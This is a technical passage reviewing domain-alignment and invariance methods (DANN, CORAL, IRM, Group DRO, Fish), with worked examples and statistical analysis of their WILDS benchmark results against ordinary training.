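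DANN also began as a method for one labelled source and one unlabelled target. Ganin and colleagues illustrate it with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. The target is the same set of points rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target. When trained with the unlabelled target points and the reversed gradient, the same network classified both correctly. DANN can be adapted to domain generalization by dropping the target and giving the domain classifier one output for each training domain.

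The theory behind DANN bounds the error in the target domain. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound is

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{distance between domains} + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains. DANN lowers the first two terms. It has no direct control over $\beta$, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that people often treat $\beta$ as a constant although it depends on the features. A feature extractor can make two domains indistinguishable by discarding the information that a classifier needs, and $\beta$ then rises.

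Label shift causes this problem for both CORAL and DANN. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains, one with 50% positive examples and the other with 90%. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain therefore labels half of the examples in the second as positive. It mislabels at least 40% of the examples there, so its accuracy is at most 60%. A classifier that ignored the domains could have been right every time. Alignment therefore suits domains that differ in appearance but have similar label frequencies, such as the balanced hospitals in Camelyon17. It suits iWildCam less well, because a feature that identifies impala should have a higher average where impala are common.

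### IRM: the same best predictor in every domain

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets the features differ between domains in how often they occur. What has to stay the same is their relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features $\phi$ such that one predictor $w$ on top of them is the best choice in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_d(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

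This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains a minimization. Checking a candidate $\phi$ requires finding the best predictor for each domain and seeing whether these predictors are the same. For the usual losses, the constraint means that examples with the same features have the same expected label in every domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate the IRM constraint with an example in which the task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. The noise between $Y$ and $X_2$ has variance 1, while the noise between $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, so $X_2$ is by far the better predictor. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. These weights depend on the noise, and the prediction would be far off in a new domain where something else sets $X_2$ to a million.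 A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains and still works in the new one. Pooling the training data favours $X_2$, which the IRM constraint rules out.

Solving the two-level problem for a neural network is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a number $w$, fix $w$ at 1, and compute how fast each domain's loss would change if $w$ moved:

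$$\Omega_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_d \Big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R_d(w \cdot \phi) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the whole model, including its last layer. The derivative shows whether a domain's loss would fall if the outputs were scaled slightly up or down, and it is zero when neither change would help. Fixing $w$ closes a loophole much like the one in CORAL. Otherwise, the model could shrink its features, enlarge $w$ to compensate, and drive the penalty towards zero without changing its predictions.

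In the roof example, take $\phi(z) = z$. The derivative of $(w - a_d)^2$ is $2(w - a_d)$, so at $w = 1$ the two countries give

$$2(1 - 1.2) = -0.4, \qquad 2(1 - 0.8) = +0.4$$

The pooled gradient is zero, so ordinary training has nothing left to improve. The IRM penalty squares each domain's derivative before adding them, so the disagreement that cancels out in the pooled data produces a penalty of $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$.

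The penalty weight decides what training does about this disagreement. Let the model rescale its only feature, so that $\phi(z) = cz$. The derivative at $w = 1$ becomes $2c(c - a_d)$, and the full objective is

$$\big[(c - 1.2)^2 + (c - 0.8)^2\big]\,(1 + 4\lambda c^2)$$

The table gives its value at the ordinary solution, $c = 1$, and at its lowest point. Weights of 1 and 1,000 are the smallest and largest that Koh and colleagues tried for IRM.

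| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Objective at $c = 1$ | Lowest value of the objective | Value of $c$ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 320.08 | 2.08 | 0.0002 |

With a weight of 1, the model barely changes. With a weight of 1,000, the best solution is to ignore the roofs and predict zero for every village, because a constant prediction of zero has no penalty. The prediction loss at that point is 26 times as high as at $c = 1$. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the all-zero predictor has no penalty and rely on the prediction loss to exclude it, but here a weight of 1,000 makes the penalty outweigh the prediction loss. At this weight, the objective also has a much higher local minimum near $c = 0.96$, with a value of about 307. Gradient descent with small steps from $c = 1$ would stop there and keep the feature almost unchanged. Arjovsky and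 colleagues warn that the objective is non-convex and that results depend on the starting point, and both are true even of this one-parameter model.

Whether IRM should drop the roof feature depends on the country where the model is used next. If the slope there is $a$, the model with $w = 1$ has a loss of $(1 - a)^2$ and the zero model has a loss of $a^2$, so keeping the feature is better when $a$ is above 0.5. In a country where metal roofs are a sign of poverty, the zero model would have the lower loss. IRM penalizes the use of a feature whenever its slope changes between countries, even if the change is from 1.2 to 0.8 and the feature is useful in both.

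IRM was meant for domain generalization from the start, and its main demonstration is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues label handwritten digits by whether they are below five, then flip a quarter of the labels, so shape alone can predict at most 75% of them. They also colour the digits so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test domain. IRM came close to that, but the task fits its assumptions unusually well. The domains differ only in how reliable the colour is, and colour is a strong enough cue to mislead ordinary training.

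Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for IRM with linear models. With $d$ observed variables and features of rank $r$, invariance in training carries over to new domains if there are more than about $d - r + d/r$ training domains and these differ in sufficiently varied ways. For 100 variables and features of rank 10, that means about 100 domains. They did not manage to prove a version for non-linear models, though two domains were enough in Colored MNIST. They also expect ordinary training to do well when people assign the labels by looking at the input, since the relation between input and label is then often stable. The labels in iWildCam and Camelyon17 were assigned this way, but the wealth index in PovertyMap comes from surveys, which makes it a more natural case for IRM.

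The code estimates the penalty from a handful of examples. Squaring a noisy derivative overestimates the penalty on average, because the noise is squared too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore split each domain's examples into two halves, compute the derivative on each, and multiply the two results. WILDS defaults to eight examples per domain, so each half has four. The product is correct on average if the halves are independent draws, which can fail to hold in small domains. It can also be negative in any single batch.

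### Group DRO: more weight for the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst training group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{d} R_d(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, optimize this with a running weight $q_d$ for each group. The weights are positive and add up to one. At each step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a step size times its current loss, rescales the weights so that they again add up to one, and updates the model with each group's gradient in proportion to its weight:

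$$q_d \leftarrow \frac{q_d\, e^{\eta_q R_d(\theta)}}{\sum_{j} q_j\, e^{\eta_q R_j(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_d q_d \nabla R_d(\theta)$$

Suppose two hospitals have losses of 0.2 and 0.7 and equal starting weights. With a step size of 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used, the second hospital's weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.501 in one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.62 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 1,000. Normally the second hospital's loss would fall as its weight grew, and the weights would settle. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found it unstable.

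Group DRO aims for even performance across domains, which is different from invariance. A model can be equally accurate in every training domain and still rely on a spurious feature in all of them. In the roof example, the loss at $w = 1$ is 0.04 in both countries, and any other $w$ raises the loss in one of them. Group DRO therefore produces the same model as ordinary training, which has an IRM penalty of 0.32.

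Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst training group, was designed for subpopulation shift. The worst group's loss is the highest possible on any mixture of the training groups, so minimizing it protects against any change in their proportions. This protection does not extend to a new hospital, which is not a mixture of the old ones. Koh and colleagues still ran Group DRO on the domain generalization datasets "for completeness". The comparison is useful because Group DRO uses the same domain labels as the other methods and worst-group performance is a metric for several WILDS datasets.

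Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO more informative groups than a hospital number. In Waterbirds, they made a group for each combination of bird type and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. These groups identify the images where the shortcut from background to bird fails. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with Group DRO. Most of that gain came from rebalancing, since drawing the groups equally often reached 88.0%. On a language task about whether one sentence contradicts another, rebalancing did not help (64.8%, against 66.4% for ordinary training), while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

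Sagawa and colleagues also found that Group DRO needs regularization, meaning limits on how closely a model fits its training data. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves every group with a loss near zero and no worst group to correct. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, networks trained to that point scored 41.1% in the worst group with both Group DRO and ordinary training. When they stopped training early, Group DRO scored 88.3% and ordinary training scored 25.0%.

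### Fish: gradients that point the same way

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, compare the updates that different domains call for. Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the loss on domain $i$. If the inner product $G_i \cdot G_j$ is positive, a small step that lowers the loss in one domain also lowers it in the other, which suggests that the step relies on something the two have in common. If it is negative, progress in one domain comes at the expense of the other. Their objective therefore subtracts the average inner product over pairs of the $S$ training domains from the average loss:

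$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} R_i(\theta) \;-\; \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

The number $\gamma$ plays the part of the penalty weight. Minimizing this directly is expensive, because the gradient of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives of the loss. Fish, the algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose, approximates it with first derivatives only:

1. Make a copy $\tilde\theta$ of the current parameters $\theta$.
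2. Go through the domains in random order. For each one, draw a batch and take an ordinary gradient step on the copy, with learning rate $\alpha$.
3. Move the original parameters part of the way to the copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$.

Nothing in these steps mentions an inner product. It enters because the copy has already moved when it reaches the second domain. With two domains and second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, the second gradient is approximately $G_2 - \alpha H_2 G_1$ rather than $G_2$. In the opposite order, it is $G_1 - \alpha H_1 G_2$. Averaged over the two orders, the copy moves by about

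$$-\alpha (G_1 + G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2 G_1 + H_1 G_2)$$

The first term is ordinary training. The bracket in the second term is exactly the gradient of $G_1 \cdot G_2$, so the extra movement increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove the general version for small $\alpha$. The shortcut doesn't let them set $\gamma$ directly, but in a variant that does, they found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference. In one of their experiments, Fish was about ten times faster than direct optimization.

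They illustrate the method with four binary features, two training domains and one test domain. Every domain has the same three kinds of examples:

| Share of examples | Features that equal 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0 |
| 40% | the first, and one other that depends on the domain | 1 |
| 10% | only the first | 0 in 70% of cases, 1 in 30% |

The extra feature in the second row is the second feature in one training domain, the third in the other and the fourth in the test domain. A model that predicts 1 whenever the second or third feature is present gets the first two rows and 70% of the last right, so its training accuracy is $50 + 40 + 7 = 97\%$. Neither feature appears in the test domain, so there the model always predicts 0 and scores $50 + 7 = 57\%$. A model that relies on the first feature scores $50 + 40 + 3 = 93\%$ in every domain. Ordinary training produced the first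 model, with 97% in training and 57% on the test domain, while Fish produced the second, with 93% on both.

The method assumes that there is a shared feature for the gradients to agree on, and the roof example has none. Its gradients at $w = 1$ are −0.4 and +0.4, with an inner product of −0.16, but the minimum of the objective stays at $w = 1$ for $\gamma$ below 0.25. Above 0.25 the objective has no minimum, because the inner product keeps growing as $w$ moves away from both slopes and the predictions get worse. Large gradients that agree improve the objective even when they are large because the model is bad. Shi and colleagues normalized the inner product when they optimized it directly, to stop the gradients from exploding.

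Like IRM, Fish was designed for domain generalization. In a larger synthetic test, Shi and colleagues trained models to tell squares from ovals. Each training domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape, while the test images used the same colours assigned at random. With ten training domains, Fish reached 100% accuracy and ordinary training stayed at chance (50%). When they ran Fish on random groups of the training images instead, accuracy fell back to 50%, so in this test the whole gain came from the domain labels. But ordinary training also improved as they added domains, reaching about 95% from 40 domains on, because memorizing that many colour pairs is no longer easier than learning the shapes.

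## Did these methods beat ordinary training in the original comparison?

On nine of the ten WILDS datasets, none of the three methods Koh and colleagues tested (CORAL, IRM and Group DRO) clearly beat ordinary training (ERM) on the shifted test data. The exception was CivilComments, where most of the gain came from resampling the training data. The comparison did not include DANN or Fish.

### How the models were trained

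Koh and colleagues used a standard network for each dataset. ResNet and DenseNet are image networks, and DistilBERT is a small language model.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rate | Batch size | Maximum passes over the data | Replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | 0.00003 | 16 | 12 | 3 seeds |
| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121 | 0.001 | 32 | 5 | 10 seeds |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121 | 0.0001 | 64 | 50 | 3 seeds |
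| PovertyMap | ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 64 | 200 | 5 folds, one seed each |
| Amazon | DistilBERT | 0.00001 | 8 | 3 | 3 seeds |

The iWildCam and FMoW networks had already been trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photos, and DistilBERT had been trained on general text. The Camelyon17 network had no earlier training.

The team tuned these settings for ERM. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, for example, they tried three learning rates, each with three strengths of a standard penalty on large parameters. They then generally reused the chosen settings for the other methods, which favours ERM if those methods work best with different settings. For CORAL and IRM, they also tuned the weight on each method's own penalty, trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM. Group DRO has no such weight. They used the OOD validation set to make these choices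 and to decide when to stop training.

The ranges of penalty weights searched for CORAL and IRM did not include zero, so the search could not turn the penalty off even if it hurt performance. Both methods also sampled all domains equally often, so a gap between either of them and ERM could come from the penalty or from the resampling. Training with equal sampling and no penalty would separate the two effects, but Koh and colleagues report such a run only for CivilComments.

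All methods used the same total batch size. With the default of eight examples per domain, a batch of 16 camera-trap photos covers two of the 243 training cameras, so CORAL compares one pair of cameras at each step.

### Test scores

The table gives the scores on the OOD test sets, with standard deviations across replicates in brackets. Higher is better for every metric.

| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy |
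|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.0 (1.3) | 70.3 (6.4) | 32.3 (1.3) | 0.45 (0.06) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| CORAL | 32.8 (0.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 31.7 (1.2) | 0.44 (0.06) | 52.9 (0.8) |
| IRM | 15.1 (4.9) | 64.2 (8.1) | 30.0 (1.4) | 0.43 (0.07) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Group DRO | 23.9 (2.1) | 68.4 (7.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 0.39 (0.06) | 53.3 (0.0) |

ERM had the higher average in 14 of these 15 comparisons. All three comparisons on a dataset use the same ERM runs, so they are not independent. A lucky set of ERM runs would make every other method look worse on that dataset.

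Ordinary training (ERM) also beat the invariance methods on the other datasets. On RxRx1, where models identify genetic treatments from images of cells, ERM reached 29.9% accuracy, CORAL 28.4%, Group DRO 23.0% and IRM 8.2%. On Py150, the code-completion dataset, ERM reached 67.9%, CORAL and Group DRO 65.9% and IRM 64.3%. Koh and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recently found similar results on older domain generalization datasets.

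### Which differences exceed the noise?

A standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. To compare two averages, one needs the standard error of their difference. With $n$ runs of each method and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

For CORAL and ERM on Camelyon17, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(7.7^2 + 6.4^2)/10} \approx 3.2$ points, so CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is about 3.4 standard errors. Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is about 0.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

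The next table applies the formula to the four datasets that have repeated runs on a fixed split. Each cell gives the difference from ERM in points, followed by the same difference in standard errors.

| Dataset | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | +1.8 (2.4) | −15.9 (5.4) | −7.1 (5.0) |
| Camelyon17 | −10.8 (3.4) | −6.1 (1.9) | −1.9 (0.6) |
| FMoW | −0.6 (0.6) | −2.3 (2.1) | −1.5 (1.7) |
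| Amazon | −0.9 (1.4) | −1.4 (2.1) | −0.5 (1.1) |

With ten runs per method, two equally good methods would differ by more than about 2.1 standard errors one time in twenty. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so this threshold rises to about 2.8, and it can reach 4.3 when nearly all the variation comes from one method. By this standard, three of the twelve differences are clear. IRM and Group DRO did worse than ERM on iWildCam, and CORAL did worse than ERM on Camelyon17. The other nine differences are compatible with no difference between the methods.

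CORAL's lead on iWildCam, the only positive entry, is one of those nine. Its standard error comes almost entirely from the ERM runs, because the three CORAL runs agreed to within about 0.1 points. That agreement is probably luck, since the same CORAL models had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the validation cameras and 3.5 on the familiar ones. CORAL also scored lower than ERM on the validation cameras, at 37.0 against 37.4. Koh and colleagues did not count CORAL's lead as an improvement.

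Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, give further reasons not to read much into small differences on iWildCam and FMoW. They found that validation and test scores correlate only weakly on iWildCam, so validation scores are a poor guide to which model will do best on the test cameras. They also raised the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW, with minor changes to the training settings, so ordinary training can do better than the ERM scores from 2021.

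On PovertyMap, the standard deviations reflect differences between folds, so the methods should be compared within each fold instead, but the published averages do not allow this. CORAL and IRM had correlations 0.01 and 0.02 lower than ERM in the test countries but 0.01 and 0.02 higher in the validation countries, so there is little reason to believe that either method differs from ERM. Group DRO did worse more consistently, with a lower correlation than ERM on both validation sets and both test sets, whether measured over all places or in the weaker of the urban and rural groups.

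### One hospital decides the Camelyon17 result

On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 3.4 standard errors below ERM, which is strong evidence that CORAL, trained this way, does worse at the test hospital. It is much weaker evidence about new hospitals in general, because the runs with different seeds were all tested on the same hospital.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital | Training hospitals (ID) |
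|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) | 93.2 (5.2) |
| CORAL | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| IRM | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| Group DRO | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) | 93.7 (5.2) |

At the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, all three alternatives scored slightly higher than ERM. CORAL's lead was 1.3 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, so it may well be noise. But if the two hospitals had swapped roles, the main result might have been a rough tie between the methods. Early stopping inflates every method's validation score, and Koh and colleagues also used those scores to choose the penalty weight for CORAL and IRM.

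This is still a bad result for CORAL, since alignment should suit Camelyon17 better than the other four main datasets. CORAL matched or beat ERM at four hospitals but scored almost 11 points lower than ERM at the hospital whose images looked most different, where robustness to appearance would have been most useful.

### Average scores and familiar domains

Some of the official metrics are too coarse to show small drops in performance. Amazon's is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and ERM and IRM differ by only one of that reviewer's 75 reviews. ERM's lead is clear in average accuracy, which uses all 100,050 test reviews. ERM scored 71.9%, compared with 71.1% for CORAL, 70.5% for IRM and 70.0% for Group DRO, so the three methods were roughly four to eight standard errors behind.

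FMoW is similar. The official score depends on Africa alone, where CORAL was only 0.6 points behind ERM, but in the other four regions CORAL was 2.4 to 3.1 points behind. Average accuracy on the later images was 53.0% for ERM, 50.5% for CORAL and 50.8% for IRM, and both deficits are more than six standard errors. So CORAL and IRM did slightly worse than ERM on these two datasets.

An invariance method might be less accurate than ordinary training on familiar domains, because it discards features that work only there, but it should do better on new domains. The table gives each method's score on familiar domains, followed by its score on new ones.

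| Dataset and metric | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 → 31.0 | 43.5 → 32.8 | 22.4 → 15.1 | 37.5 → 23.9 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7 → 53.0 | 57.2 → 50.5 | 57.7 → 50.8 | 59.4 → 52.1 |
| Amazon, average accuracy | 74.7 → 71.9 | 73.4 → 71.1 | 72.9 → 70.5 | 72.5 → 70.0 |
| Py150, method and class tokens | 75.4 → 67.9 | 70.6 → 65.9 | 67.3 → 64.3 | 70.8 → 65.9 |

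Only CORAL on iWildCam has the expected pattern, with a lower score on familiar cameras and a higher one on new cameras, but neither change is clearly distinguishable from noise. On FMoW, CORAL scored 2.5 points lower on both earlier and later images, so the drop between the two periods stayed at 6.7 points, as would be expected if the model were slightly worse at recognizing buildings in general.

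On Py150, accuracy fell 7.5 points from familiar to new repositories with ERM, 4.7 with CORAL and 3.0 with IRM. The drop alone overstates IRM's robustness, because IRM had the lowest accuracy on both kinds of repository and its drop was small only because it did so much worse on the familiar ones. IRM's result on iWildCam is more extreme. Its drop was less than half of ERM's, but its macro F1 on familiar cameras was only 22.4, below ERM's score on new ones. Koh and colleagues suspect that the code's estimate of the IRM penalty is biased for cameras with few photos, but they did not test this.

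### The search chose weak penalties

On Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap, the search picked the lowest weight in each method's range, 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM. On Amazon and Py150, it picked 1 for both methods, which is the middle of CORAL's range and the bottom of IRM's. Koh and colleagues do not give the chosen weights for iWildCam or RxRx1.

On these three datasets, the search selected the lowest penalty weight, so none of the stronger penalties scored better on the validation domains. Those domains were also new to the models, so if a stronger invariance penalty had helped with new hospitals, years or countries, the validation scores could have shown it. The poor test results therefore did not arise because the search selected too strong a penalty when a weaker one in the range did better on validation data.

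The best weight was the lowest one tried, so the true optimum may lie below the range, perhaps at 0.01 or zero. Even the lowest weight may not be mild. CORAL's penalty grows with the scale of the network's features, so a weight of 0.1 can have a negligible effect in one network and a severe effect in another.

On the molecule dataset OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL and IRM did much worse than ERM even with the lowest penalty weights. Koh and colleagues again used 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM. The metric is average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the molecules that test positive above the others. On the training molecules, ERM scored 36.1%, CORAL 20.0% and IRM 15.9%, so the CORAL and IRM models had failed to learn even the training data. On new molecules, ERM scored 27.2%, CORAL 17.9% and IRM 15.6%. The penalty may not be the only cause, because the training molecules fall into 44,930 structural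 families averaging 7.8 molecules each, and sampling such small groups equally also changes the training mixture a great deal.

The search was also limited by how well results on the validation domains predicted results on the test domains. On Camelyon17, CORAL's chosen weight gave good results at the validation hospital and poor ones at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues report test scores only for the chosen weights, so a stronger penalty might have done better at the test hospital. A user with labels from only the first four hospitals could not have checked this.

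### The exception: CivilComments

Koh and colleagues score the toxicity classifiers in CivilComments on 16 overlapping groups. Each of eight demographic identities has two groups, one for toxic comments that mention it and one for non-toxic ones. The official score is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. ERM averaged 92.2% accuracy but reached only 56.0% in the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

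Much of ERM's problem is that toxic comments are a minority of the training data, so a model can keep its average loss low while missing many of them. A simple remedy is to sample toxic and harmless comments equally often, which Koh and colleagues tried with and without the identity metadata. With the metadata, they divided the comments into four groups by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. They chose that identity because, among harmless comments in an earlier run, accuracy was lowest on those that mentioned it.

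| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2 (0.2 or less) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Equal sampling | toxic or harmless | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | toxic or harmless | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | the four groups | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | the four groups | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | the four groups | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
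| Group DRO | the four groups | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, without using identity labels, improved performance by 13.2 points, compared with 14.0 for Group DRO. The 0.8-point difference is less than one standard error over the five runs.

CORAL and IRM scored about ten points above ERM, but so did a run that sampled the same four groups equally and used no penalty. Compared with that run, CORAL's penalty changed the score by −0.6 points and IRM's by +0.1. Koh and colleagues conclude that the resampling produced the gains and that the penalties had little effect. They add that the search again picked the lowest penalty weights, but the CORAL weight they report is 10, the highest value in their stated range. Either that weight is a misprint or they used another range for this dataset. The conclusion about the penalties holds in both cases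 because it rests on the comparison with the equal-sampling run.

Group DRO scored 3.8 points higher than equal sampling when both used the four groups, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. Its adjustable weights may have made up for a poor choice of groups, since equal sampling of the four groups did worse on the test data than equal sampling by toxicity alone. But the four groups did slightly better on the validation data, 66.6% to 65.9%, so that ranking is not stable. The identity labels made little difference to Group DRO, which scored 69.1% without them and 70.0% with them. Accuracy improved slightly for comments mentioning Black people and fell for some other groups, such as harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people.

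## Did unlabelled data or newer invariance methods change the result?

Unlabelled data and newer invariance methods mostly did not change the result. CORAL and DANN were designed to use unlabelled examples from the test domains, but even with these examples they did not beat ordinary training (ERM). Some later methods did beat ERM, by a few points on several datasets and by a lot on Camelyon17. Where researchers have checked the source of a gain, the domain labels usually contributed little.

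### Alignment with unlabelled test data

In the original comparison, CORAL could match the training hospitals to one another but not to the test hospital. The 2021 update by Sagawa and colleagues made matching to the test domains possible on most datasets. It added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the Camelyon17 test hospital, 173,208 FMoW images from the test years, 55,275 PovertyMap images from the test countries and 268,761 Amazon reviews by the test reviewers. None of these examples are used for scoring. iWildCam had no unlabelled photos from the test cameras, so the team used 819,120 photos from 3,215 other cameras.

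CORAL and DANN treated the labelled training examples as one domain and the unlabelled examples as another. Their penalties did not use finer metadata, such as which of the 243 training cameras took a photo. Sagawa and colleagues suggest using that metadata in future work.

They ran more than 600 experiments and tuned every method separately on each dataset with a random search, so CORAL and DANN no longer used settings chosen for ERM. On most of the image datasets, they trained all methods, including ERM, with data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as shifts in colour). On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, so an alignment method trained on augmented images has to exceed 82.0% to show a benefit from alignment.

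The table gives scores on the OOD test sets, with standard deviations across replicates in brackets.

| Dataset and metric | ERM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) |
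| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) |

ERM had the higher average in all twelve comparisons. About half of the differences are too large to be noise: DANN on Camelyon17 (3.6 standard errors, assuming ten runs as before), CORAL on iWildCam, and both methods on PovertyMap and OGB-MolPCBA. The FMoW differences are all smaller than one standard error, and the Amazon difference amounts to less than one correctly classified review for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

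On PovertyMap, both methods also did worse in the training countries, where the correlation fell from 0.66 with ERM to 0.54 with CORAL and 0.50 with DANN. These drops were about as large as those in the new countries, so alignment seems to have made the models worse at estimating wealth in general.

On Camelyon17, DANN scored below even the ERM models trained without augmentation. This is the most surprising result, because hospitals that differ mainly in staining ought to suit DANN. Label shift may explain this. The labelled patches are half tumour and half normal, but balancing patches requires labels. If tumour is rare in the unlabelled pool, as it is in the natural mix, a feature that detects tumours will differ between the two pools, and DANN will push the network to remove it.

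CORAL's small lead on iWildCam in the original comparison (32.8 against 31.0) became a deficit of 4.3 points. CORAL now aligned two large pools of photos instead of pairs of training cameras, so this isn't a replication, but it doesn't support the idea that the earlier lead was real. On OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL's deficit fell from 9.3 points when it aligned structural families averaging eight molecules each to 1.7 points when it aligned two large pools. That fits the suspicion that very small domains had caused much of the earlier deficit.

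A bug could also explain results this poor, so Sagawa and colleagues tested their code on DomainNet, a standard adaptation dataset, by training on photographs and testing on sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ERM there. This suggests that the DANN implementation works on at least one shift of the kind researchers usually study. CORAL's result could be due to either the method or its implementation.

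The unlabelled images contained useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on them with their true labels, worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 34.8% to 58.7%, and macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 32.2 to 44.0. Domain-alignment methods achieved none of this gain. Noisy Student and SwAV, which do not align domains, achieved a little of it on FMoW.

### Fish: gains that mostly survive random grouping

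Fish, which favours updates that help several domains at once, did better than the older invariance methods. Shi and colleagues tested it on six WILDS datasets with the benchmark's standard networks and reran ERM themselves.

| Dataset and metric | Fish | ERM, published | ERM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 74.7 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 34.6 | 32.8 | 30.9 |
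| PovertyMap, overall correlation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 72.8 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 25.1 |

Shi and colleagues report four wins for Fish and describe it as similar to the best method on the other two datasets, Amazon and iWildCam. That is fair for Amazon but not for iWildCam, where Fish scored nine points below the published ERM result and three below the ERM result they obtained themselves. They attribute Fish's weaker performance on these two datasets to the large number of domains, and acknowledge that it struggles to outperform ERM under that condition.

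The four wins also need qualifying. The PovertyMap figures are overall correlations, whereas the official score covers only the weaker of the urban and rural groups. On CivilComments, rebalancing alone accounts for most of the gain over ERM. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often had already reached 69.2%, so Fish adds 3.6 points. On Camelyon17, Fish's lead over the published ERM result is about 1.5 standard errors, with ten runs of each.

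On Camelyon17, FMoW, CivilComments and iWildCam, Shi and colleagues first trained a model with ERM and then continued with Fish. They found that Fish worked best on Camelyon17 when it started from a model that had not yet converged, and on FMoW when it started from one that had. When to stop the initial ERM training is therefore an extra setting, chosen separately for each dataset, that plain ERM doesn't have.

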